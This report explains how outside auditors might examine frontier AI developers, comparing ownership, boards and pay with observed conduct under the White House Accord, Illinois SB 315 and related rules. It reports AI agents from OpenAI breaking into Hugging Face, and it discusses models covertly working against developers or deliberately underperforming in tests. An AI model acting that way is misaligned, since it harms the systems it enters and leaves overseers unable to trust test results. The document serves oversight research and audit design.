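# Auditing AI developers: institutional conflicts of interest or observed conduct

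## Two things an auditor of an AI company can look at

In an audit of an AI developer, someone independent of the company gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A developer here means a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The auditor can look at the company's standing arrangements, such as who owns it, who sits on its board and whom its safety staff answer to. The auditor can also look at what the company has done, such as whether it ran the tests it had promised and how it handled an incident. Most audits will cover some of both, but auditors have limited time and access, so they must choose which evidence to rely on, and they can report only conclusions which that evidence supports.

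In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside assessors that study AI models for safety risks. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had promised independent assessment of its safety controls. California sued OpenAI the same week.

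### What counts as an audit

The usual definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation meets the audit criteria.

An auditor judges a company against criteria. The current edition of ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies to serve as criteria. An auditor can therefore hold a developer to its safety framework, the published policy that states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. However, a company with a lax framework can pass. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from an English accountants'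 institute, lists relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability as the characteristics of suitable criteria, and a framework that a developer wrote for itself may well lack completeness or neutrality.

Independence means, at least, that auditors have no responsibility for the thing they examine. The European Union Agency for Railways treats this condition as fundamental in its glossary entry *Audit*. ICAEW's guidance also requires the report to have at least one intended user other than the auditor and the party responsible for the subject matter. A private memo to the managers who ran the tests fails that condition, even if the work in it is good.

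*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders verify an AI developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Most current outside scrutiny does not include such access.

A model evaluation is narrower. The evaluator gives the AI system tasks and records what it does, such as whether it can break into a test network or refuses a request for help with a weapon. These tests are useful. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found problems developers then fixed before release. But these tests don't assess the company as a whole. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about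 the whole organisation. A model that a company uses only internally can still do harm, and tests of the public product won't reveal it.

A safety index grades developers against one another using what they publish. Its compilers don't need anyone's permission and can cover many companies at once. But public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and a reader can't tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

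An investigation after an incident works backwards from what went wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit examined what had happened. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on OpenAI's premises at first and six in the end, and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. An investigation like this can uncover a cause that no auditor would have thought to test for. But it covers only areas where a failure has already appeared, so it gives little idea of how the company behaves on an ordinary day.

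By these definitions, the work that OpenAI announced in November is mostly model evaluation, with some checking of the company's safeguards. According to ITPro's summary, Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of these organisations has the stated job of examining the board, executives' pay or the authority to release a model.

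### Conflict of interest

The standard account of conflict of interest goes back to *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A later version, *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson 2004), describes circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to influence a professional's decisions about a primary interest, such as a patient's health, more than it should. Professional duty gives the primary interest priority. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, like a doctor's interest in earning a living, and may even be a necessary part of the work.

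In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine drew on Thompson's work for a report on conflicts of interest in medical research, education and practice. Its chapter of definitions, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, where Thompson had referred to a tendency. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives way to the influence, so identifying one is a judgement about the situation and does not accuse the person in it. Once a secondary interest has actually distorted someone's judgement, the committee no longer considers the matter mainly a conflict of interest, but another kind of offence, such as misconduct or a kickback, that calls for different procedures.

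Two sources already cited here show how common conflicts of interest are. Mother Jones, which criticises OpenAI's terms for its assessors, discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for much more outside auditing, and its writers include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if the argument succeeds. These interests give a reader reason to check both texts, but they don't make anything in them false.

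In the chapter *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (Institute of Medicine, 2009), the same report extends the definition of a conflict to cases where an institution's own finances, or those of its senior officials, could unduly influence decisions about its primary interests. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of this kind in every frontier AI developer, because the company that competes on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own systems are too risky to release. Safety teams may then come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

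The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a doctor's profession fixes the primary duty, whereas an AI company's directors also owe something to shareholders. The directors might argue that the tension between safety and revenue is what the Institute of Medicine's committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which two duties clash and neither takes priority. That argument is somewhat plausible for the company as a whole, but much less so for an employee who judges whether a model is safe to release. In making that judgement, the employee's primary duty is safety, and the launch date is a secondary interest.

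### One release, seen three ways

California's lawsuit combines claims about what AI agents did and what the company values, which an auditor has to examine separately. In the passage that ITPro quotes, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing both a "loss of control" and an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

Structural arrangements are the standing features of a company that shape its incentives: ownership, funding, board, pay, reporting lines and veto powers. Some create conflicts of interest and others reduce them. Conduct is what the company did: its decisions and disclosures, the tests it ran or skipped, and the commitments it kept or broke. Model behaviour is what the AI system does in tests or in use. It is separate from conduct, because a well-run company can produce a badly behaved model and a reckless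 company can produce a harmless one.

Financial auditors use walkthroughs to see how such things connect. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same documents and systems as the staff. The technique is set out in *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. An auditor of an AI developer could follow a release in the same way, as in the following invented case.

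A developer's safety framework requires a model to attempt forty simulated break-ins before any release. If it completes ten or more, the release must wait for extra safeguards. The head of safety has to sign off on the release. Much of her pay is in company shares, and she reports to the head of product, who has promised customers a date. The chief executive can overrule her, and the board hears about a release only afterwards. These arrangements are the company's structure, which an auditor can read in contracts, charters and organisation charts, even a year before the model exists. They show who could stop the release and what those people stood to lose by stopping it.

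The testing team had planned on three weeks but got nine days, and it ran twenty-eight of the forty planned break-in tests. The head of safety wrote a memo asking for time to run the other twelve. The release committee recorded in its minutes that twenty-eight was enough, and she signed off. These events are conduct, and an auditor can find evidence of them in the test logs, the memo and the minutes.

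The model completed seven of the twenty-eight tests. The company published only this result, which describes the model's behaviour, and accurately reported that it was below the threshold of ten. At the same rate, however, the twelve missing tests would have produced three more completions, for a total of ten, and the framework would have required the company to delay the release.

An auditor who saw only the published score would have found nothing wrong. One who read only the contracts would have correctly reported a conflict of interest without knowing whether it had ever mattered. One who read only the logs would have found that twelve tests were missing but not why, since a fully independent head of safety might have lost the same tests to a broken server. The conflict of interest would still have existed if the team had run all forty tests and the model had completed eight.

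The sign-off in this story is a control, a procedure for preventing or catching a failure. An auditor can examine both a control's design, which is a matter of structure, and its operation, which is a matter of conduct. To assess design under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor asks whether the control would achieve its purpose if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. The invented sign-off is poorly designed because the chief executive can set it aside and the framework has no rule for an incomplete set of tests. To assess operation, the auditor checks whether staff followed the procedure over a period, and for this release they didn't. Under the standard, a control is also deficient if there is a reasonable possibility that it will fail to prevent or detect an error, even if no error has yet occurred. Concern about conflicts of interest rests on similar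 reasoning, applied here to a procedure.

One walkthrough is usually enough to judge design. Judging operation takes more, since tests over a longer period give better evidence. The analogy with accounting is slightly weaker here because a large company records thousands of similar transactions a year, while a developer may release only a handful of major models.

### What neither side shows plainly

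Model opacity is the limit on how well anyone, including the developer, can predict a model's behavior from its workings or from tests. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) give the example of an attacker who tampers with training data. The tampering may leave no perceptible trace in the finished model, in which case an auditor who examines only that model will miss it. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the process because they can't establish safety from the result alone. A capable system might also deliberately underperform in a test for strategic reasons, and Brundage and colleagues expect this to become more likely. In the invented release, seven completions out of twenty-eight might understate what the model could do. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated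 the Hugging Face breach, conceded afterwards that the field lacks good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing and aiming at.

Organisational opacity is outsiders' limited view of a company's decisions, records and informal power. An organisation chart doesn't show whose objections the chief executive takes seriously. Even the terms of outsiders' access are hard to see because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers usually grant it through one-off contracts that the public seldom reads. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Institute of Medicine's committee found that even inside a large institution, there may be no single person or office that knows all of its financial interests. In the invented case, an outsider would have had only the published score.

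### Incentives or deeds

If an auditor can read a company's test logs, memos and minutes, spending days on its share registers and reporting lines may seem unnecessary. Every developer that sells its models has a financial interest in releasing them, so finding that interest does little to distinguish a careful company from a careless one. A conflict of interest is only a risk, and a company that ran every test and acted on the results has addressed that risk as directly as it can. Doctors and researchers have long made the same argument, asking to be judged on their decisions rather than their finances.

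But the company wrote the logs and the minutes, and it helps decide which of them an auditor reads. Mother Jones reports that under the November terms, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo's assessors may speak with. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes broader access that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. Both accounts can be accurate, since broad access may come with exceptions that the company controls. Publication may also be in dispute. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that both companies sought control over what outside evaluators publish, and that OpenAI defended cuts as protection for confidential information, but it is a second-hand account of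 a Reuters report and weak evidence on its own. Ownership and reporting lines are at least harder for a company to change before an audit. An auditor therefore needs a reason to trust a record of conduct that the company largely controls.

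## What current rules and proposals tell auditors to examine

An audit's scope sets which parts of a company the auditor examines, over what period and against which criteria. Anyone drafting a scope for an AI developer in late 2026 can start from a White House accord, laws in Illinois, California and New York, a European code of practice, and two detailed proposals from researchers. These documents differ widely in the evidence they call for, and the auditor often has to infer from the wording what that evidence is.

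The simplest way to read these rules and proposals is to take each requirement in turn and decide what evidence would show that a company had met it. Some requirements concern structure. If a company must have a safety committee, the committee's charter and list of members will prove that it does. Others concern controls. The auditor needs the written procedure to judge a control's design, and records from a period of actual use to judge its operation. The rest concern outcomes, such as an incident, a repaired fault, or a model's behaviour once people use it.

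The verb in a provision is a good guide to what an auditor must examine. If a developer must maintain a release procedure, an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that it exists, without learning whether anyone has ever used it. To check that the developer follows the procedure, the auditor needs records of real releases. Many provisions impose both duties, so a single clause may require two kinds of evidence.

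### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord consists of one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

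Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the commitments, which have four layers. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems they report.

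Much of this concerns structure, since a company has to have the team, the outside assessor and the committee. But the assessor must examine "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which a company can't show just by having those bodies in place.

The company decides what it intends its controls to do, and the Accord contains no criteria for judging whether a control is any good. In the invented release described earlier, the head of safety signed off after staff had run twenty-eight of forty tests, and the chief executive could have overruled her anyway. An assessor under the Accord should report the twelve missing tests, because the company's framework required them. The chief executive's power to overrule her would pass the assessment, because the company meant him to have it.

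The assessor's task covers controls, monitoring and detection, but it also omits two bodies that the Accord creates, the internal team and the board committee. One could argue that both are controls in a broad sense, and a careful contract would say so. A company may also choose an "auditor or evaluator", so a laboratory that tests models and never looks at the organisation seems to be enough. OpenAI's November contracts for embedded evaluators, which consist mostly of model testing, easily fit that wording.

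The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will write the criteria together. According to Business Standard, the Accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing methodology. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the signatories' meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles.

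The Accord's short text has some advantages. Detailed test requirements could be out of date within months, and whoever commissions an audit can supply criteria in the contract. The auditor can also report to the board committee rather than to the managers who run releases. But two companies could both comply with the Accord through audits that have almost nothing in common.

### Illinois: an audit with criteria

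Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first US law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

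The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework from 1 January 2028. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the review of those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, the security of unreleased models, and the governance practices that ensure these measures are carried out. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

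From the same date, the developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with this part of the Act. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviation, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for them. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, a phrase from financial audit, but nobody has yet settled what those standards are for AI.

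This gives the auditor far more to examine than the Accord does. In the invented release, the twelve missing tests would probably count as a material deviation, and the report would have to include the company's reason for skipping them. An auditor assessing whether the head of safety is empowered would almost certainly have to report that she answers to the head of product. The published score might also be in scope, because the same part of the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company announced seven completed break-ins without mentioning that it had run only twenty-eight tests.

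The developer still writes the framework. It must cover all ten subjects, but the Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the framework can still be lax. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model.

DLA Piper (2026) reads the audit duty as covering only the Act's section on frameworks, and the statute supports this. The mandatory audit therefore excludes the Act's whistleblower protections, its requirement to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and its requirement to give the state a list of owners. The audit does cover the company's procedure for responding to incidents, because the framework has to describe it. The list of owners must include everyone who holds 5% or more of a private company or did so in the previous five years, but only those who hold 50% or more of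 a publicly traded one. An auditor who wants to know whether owners influenced a release will need a wider contract than the law requires.

The first round of audits is also limited because the framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day, so an auditor hired in early 2028 will have little history under the Illinois rules to examine. Older records may exist if a developer already followed a framework for other purposes. The auditor should state the period covered, since two months of compliance is much weaker evidence than a year.

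### California, New York and the European Code

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act don't require an audit, as Morrison Foerster notes, but they supply criteria and documents for one. Cooley (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports among the obligations shared by these two laws and parts of the EU's AI Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois statute closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. An auditor who prepares a checklist from the Illinois framework section can therefore reuse much of it in those two states, after checking for local differences.

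Latham & Watkins lists disclosure statements to the state among the duties that Illinois shares with its predecessors, but that alone doesn't establish that New York requires the statements to name owners. An auditor should check what New York's RAISE Act requires these statements to contain before using one as an ownership record or reporting a missing name as a breach.

Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address outside checks on AI and the people who perform them. In October 2026 the state enacted laws that create what Crowell & Moring calls an "AI auditor validation process". Rules about who may audit can improve the quality of the work, but they don't specify what the auditor should examine. A validated auditor could still agree to examine only written policies.

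Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet the AI Act. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the code's eighth commitment. Signatories must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing their processes for finding, reducing and monitoring systemic risk, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose insiders or outsiders to do the assessment. An auditor can check most of the commitment from documents, but not the reporting duty, because the auditor has to see whether the results actually reached the board.

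The same commitment covers risk culture, which is harder to classify as structure or conduct. A written policy encouraging staff to raise concerns would be structure, but whether staff do raise them, and what happens to them when they do, is conduct. Brundage and colleagues mention interviews in which staff describe a habit of cutting corners in a particular area, and such evidence would be more useful here than the policy.

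The laws and the Code also cover different harms. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the Code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, while the California and New York laws fully cover only information security. Those two laws leave out harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence, and the Code covers them only in part. A clean result under California law would therefore not show whether a company's chatbot fosters dependence.

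### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, combining evidence about its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, which includes release decisions, incident response and safety culture. An accurate audit of a single component can mislead if it overlooks an internal model, or if staff later change a filter or give the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately may become dangerous when connected. The public interface may also be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are stored on poorly protected servers.

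They also give a good reason to look at structure early. An auditor who knows who wrote a document and what incentives that person had can better judge how far to trust it. This partly answers the worry that a company controls its own record of conduct. In the invented case, the committee's minutes describe twenty-eight tests as enough. An auditor who knows that the head of product had promised customers a date will also want to see the testing team's messages.

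The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, with deeper audits allowing auditors to conclude more. At the lowest level, limited assurance, an auditor typically spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. The auditor examines the organisation through written statements, an organisation chart, a list of key staff and interviews about reporting lines. An audit at this level can reveal dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation, but not gaps between documentation and practice, because the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

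Moderate assurance takes months at least. The auditor reads release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions, interviews staff from several departments about how decisions are really made, and repeats a sample of the company's tests. One sample conclusion in the proposal is that the company followed its release gate for a particular deployment. At this level the auditor can catch sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable tests, but not problems outside the sample or determined concealment. In the invented release, the limited audit would find out whom the head of safety reports to, and the moderate one could find her memo asking for more time.

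The two higher levels don't yet exist in practice. For high assurance, auditors would stay for years, could examine any system or decision, and would review major releases as they happen. For very high assurance, they would also use hardware checks and unannounced inspections to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a baseline for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

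The estimated cost of an audit is about $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance and $1 million or more for moderate assurance, though these figures are very uncertain. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to have the required audit and up to $3 million for a later one. A moderate assurance audit could therefore cost about as much as the maximum first fine for skipping it. Both sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

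The levels tie an auditor's confidence to the breadth of the audit, so a higher level both provides better evidence and covers more of the company. This is a drawback for someone writing a scope, because a board might reasonably want very strong evidence about one release procedure and leave the rest for next year. That board would do better to specify the evidence it wants for that procedure than to request an audit at a given level.

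### Internal audit and its trade-offs

Gomez and colleagues consider the same problem for auditors inside the company. An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. The Accord's internal team could do this job, since the board committee is to receive its reports. But the Accord doesn't require the team to be separate from the executive who runs the controls. If that executive also decides the team's pay and promotions, the team loses much of its independence.

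The paper compares audits of models, systems and governance. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. System audits test whether access controls, logging and incident response work in live use. They are cheaper than model audits and their findings last longer, but they can't establish how dangerous the model itself is. Governance audits examine who makes decisions, how concerns reach senior staff and who can override a control. They cost the least and cause the least disruption because auditors rely mainly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs.

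Governance audits can fail to reflect technical reality, and Gomez and colleagues give two examples. Before its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but attackers used known vulnerabilities that it hadn't patched. In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, audits of actual practice found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures.

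They also rate governance findings as the slowest to go out of date, because companies seldom change who has the authority to make which decisions. This seems too optimistic for AI developers. Their paper describes Anthropic doubling its workforce to 1,300 and warns that new teams can change a company's risks long before the next annual audit. Formal authority may stay the same during such growth while the people who used it move elsewhere. Annual reviews are probably adequate for charters and voting rights, but less so for how releases get approved. For sudden changes, the paper suggests rapid reviews of six to eight weeks.

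Gomez and colleagues group board minutes with organisation charts as structural information, which shows how a company intends to govern safety. Minutes do contain appointments and mandates, but they are also the main record of what a board decided. An auditor who requests only structural documents should check that the minutes are included, and should read them as evidence of conduct.

### The demands side by side

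The table sorts the main demands by the evidence an auditor would need. Illinois has two rows because its mandatory audit covers only part of the Act.

| Source of the demand | Structure | Design of controls | Operation of controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal team, outside assessor, independent board committee | Monitoring of named risks, with no test of adequacy | Controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Repair of known problems; no unintended hacking by models |
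| Illinois SB 315, inside the audit | Designated senior staff; governance practices | Ten required subjects; assessment of internal controls | Compliance with the framework; senior staff's actual power | No materially false public statements |
| Illinois SB 315, outside the audit | List of owners; anonymous reporting channel | Process for handling staff disclosures | Incident reports within 72 hours; no retaliation | Incidents reported to the state |
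| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (no audit duty) | Governance arrangements in the framework | Published framework | Transparency reports and risk assessments | Incidents reported to the state |
| EU Code, eighth commitment | Named responsibility for risk and assurance | Documented division of duties | Results reach the board; healthy risk culture | None directly |
| Brundage and colleagues, limited assurance | Organisation chart; reporting lines | Policies compared with documentation | Very little | Dangerous capabilities in standard tests |
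| Brundage and colleagues, moderate assurance | As above, with wider interviews | Safety arguments and release procedures | Decision records, checklists and escalation logs | Repeated tests; past incidents |
| Gomez and colleagues, governance audit | Decision rights and oversight bodies | Escalation and override rules | Interviews and walkthroughs | None without technical evidence |

None of these rules or proposals is sufficient alone. The Accord includes a useful question about operation but no criteria. Illinois has criteria, but its audit doesn't cover owners or whistleblowers. Both proposals describe the evidence in more detail than the rules do, but no company has to follow the proposals.

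A workable scope combines elements from several rows. For the invented developer, it might cover every model release in the past twelve months, including internal-only releases. The auditor would establish whether staff ran each test the framework required, who approved any exception, what those people stood to gain, and what the board did when it found out. The contract should name the framework as a criterion and add at least one other criterion that the company didn't write, such as a published security standard.

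### The committee that exists

The most predictable failure of such an audit is to confirm that a body exists without asking what it decided. Suppose the invented developer signs the Accord after its troubled release and appoints three outside directors to a safety committee. A year later, an auditor collects the charter, the directors' biographies and the calendar, and accurately reports that the company has an independent committee that met four times and received reports from the internal team.

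The minutes of the second meeting show that the internal team told the directors about the twelve missing tests. The directors noted the report and moved to the next item. Nobody ran the tests, and the company approved its next model under the same shortened schedule. The auditor could have found this just by tracing one known problem from the team's report, through the committee, to the repair that should have come next.

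The auditor's report would have been the same if the minutes had instead shown that the directors ordered the missing tests and delayed the next model until they had the results. An auditor who confirms only that a committee exists can't tell whether it works.

Auditors make this mistake partly because of how the rules are worded. Under the Accord, a company "designates" a board committee, which it has done once it has chosen the members. The documents are also easy to obtain and understand. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can drift, often unintentionally, towards what is easiest to read rather than what matters most for risk. Illinois does better by requiring an assessment of whether senior staff are empowered as well as designated, although an auditor could still accept a job description as proof that they are empowered.

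The auditor's task here is to establish whether the committee received the information it needed, whether it reached a decision, and whether the company carried the decision out. Directors may object that an auditor who reads their minutes will start to second-guess their judgement. That is a fair concern about audits of business strategy, but this task is much narrower.

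## Examining ownership, board, pay and reporting lines

Before examining any of a developer's releases, an auditor can use its charters, share registers, employment contracts and organisation charts to find out who can stop a model's release and what each of those people would lose by doing so. Some of these documents are public, and Anthropic disclosed many details of its own arrangements when it filed to sell shares on the stock market in October 2026. Reviewing this material shows which decisions were most exposed to pressure, and so which records the auditor should read most closely, but it can't establish whether the company behaves well.

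### How to carry out the review

The auditor starts with one decision, usually a model release, and lists everyone who can start, delay or stop it. Each entry should state which document grants the power, whether the person can use it alone, and who can overrule them. The list should also cover internal use, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in the company's own tests. For the invented release described earlier, the list would include the head of safety, the release committee and the chief executive. It wouldn't include the board, because the directors only hear about a release afterwards.

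The auditor then finds out what shares, options, bonuses, outside investments, other jobs and family ties each person on the list has, as well as who appointed them and who can remove them. Dates can matter as much as amounts. Someone whose shares vest next spring may lose them if the company dismisses her this winter, so a small unvested grant may influence her more than a large holding she already owns. The share register and the signed pay terms are better evidence than a questionnaire. The auditor should also record interests that favour delay, since a director who advises a competitor might gain from a postponed launch.

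Safety staff rarely make the final release decision, but they produce the evidence for it. The auditor follows their reporting line up to the first person, if any, whose pay doesn't depend on the release. The auditor also identifies who sets the team's budget, who allocates computing time for its tests, who writes its schedule and who can dismiss its head. In the invented company, whoever cut the testing period from three weeks to nine days had a great deal of power over safety, which an organisation chart may not show.

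The last step is to compare the lists of directors, investors, suppliers and customers to find names that appear more than once. Directors of a parent company may also sit on the board of the subsidiary they oversee, and an investor may also be a supplier or a customer. An investor with few votes can still have considerable leverage if the company needs that investor's computers to train its models.

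### Grading a conflict

A review like this will turn up dozens of conflicts at any large developer, most of which won't matter much. The Institute of Medicine's committee assessed the severity of a conflict by how likely the secondary interest was to unduly influence a decision and how serious the resulting harm would be.

A conflict of interest is more likely to influence a decision when the interest is large relative to the person's other wealth, when the relationship is close or long, and when the person has wide discretion. The harm depends on what the decision affects and whether anyone else would catch a bad one. For the hypothetical head of safety, both the likelihood of influence and the potential harm are high. Much of her pay is in shares, the framework left her to decide whether twenty-eight tests were enough, and the tests concerned break-ins to computer networks. A colleague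 with the same shares who edits the model's user manual has just as large an interest but can do far less damage.

A three-point scale is probably enough for each question, because the evidence won't support finer distinctions. The auditor should report the two grades separately, since a small chance of influence over a dangerous release may call for a second person to sign off, while a strong influence over a trivial decision may need no remedy.

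### What the safety frameworks promise

A developer's safety framework is usually the easiest place to find out who decides on a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

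Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%. This suggests better governance rules are available and most companies haven't adopted them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk.

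OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board-level risk committees. Anthropic scored 25% and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI earned its score because a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them. Naver's framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee.

These scores rate documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual published summary of tests, although it had promised in its framework to share results. They also didn't judge whether a promised process was good. The invented safety committee that learned of the twelve missing tests and moved to the next agenda item could also have scored 90%.

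The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. G42 came second on governance, with 38%. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

### OpenAI

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control therefore comes from special voting rights, which let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

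Accounts differ on whether anyone other than the nonprofit can remove those directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's attorney general announced that the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint and remove them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticised the restructuring, describes the right to remove them as non-exclusive. An auditor should settle this by reading the company's certificate of incorporation, because directors have more reason to please investors who can dismiss them.

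Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, staff report on a model's capabilities and planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises on releases. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and can do so without the group's participation. Separately, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, can require further precautions or halt a release, even if the model is below the company's own risk thresholds. Transformer reports that this power comes from a commitment OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI hadn't yet written it into the framework. The auditor's list should therefore show that the board committee can block a release, while the advisory group can only advise.

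Not For Private Gain also found that the advisory group's duties don't appear in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules. OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks this framework. The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but an auditor should note that OpenAI may be able to change the group's role without amending the Frontier Governance Framework.

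The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have nearly the same members. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director, including chief executive Sam Altman, was also to sit on the Group's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. A director who approves a plan for the Group may therefore have to review it later for the Foundation. Transformer describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman, a claim about informal power that no charter could confirm.

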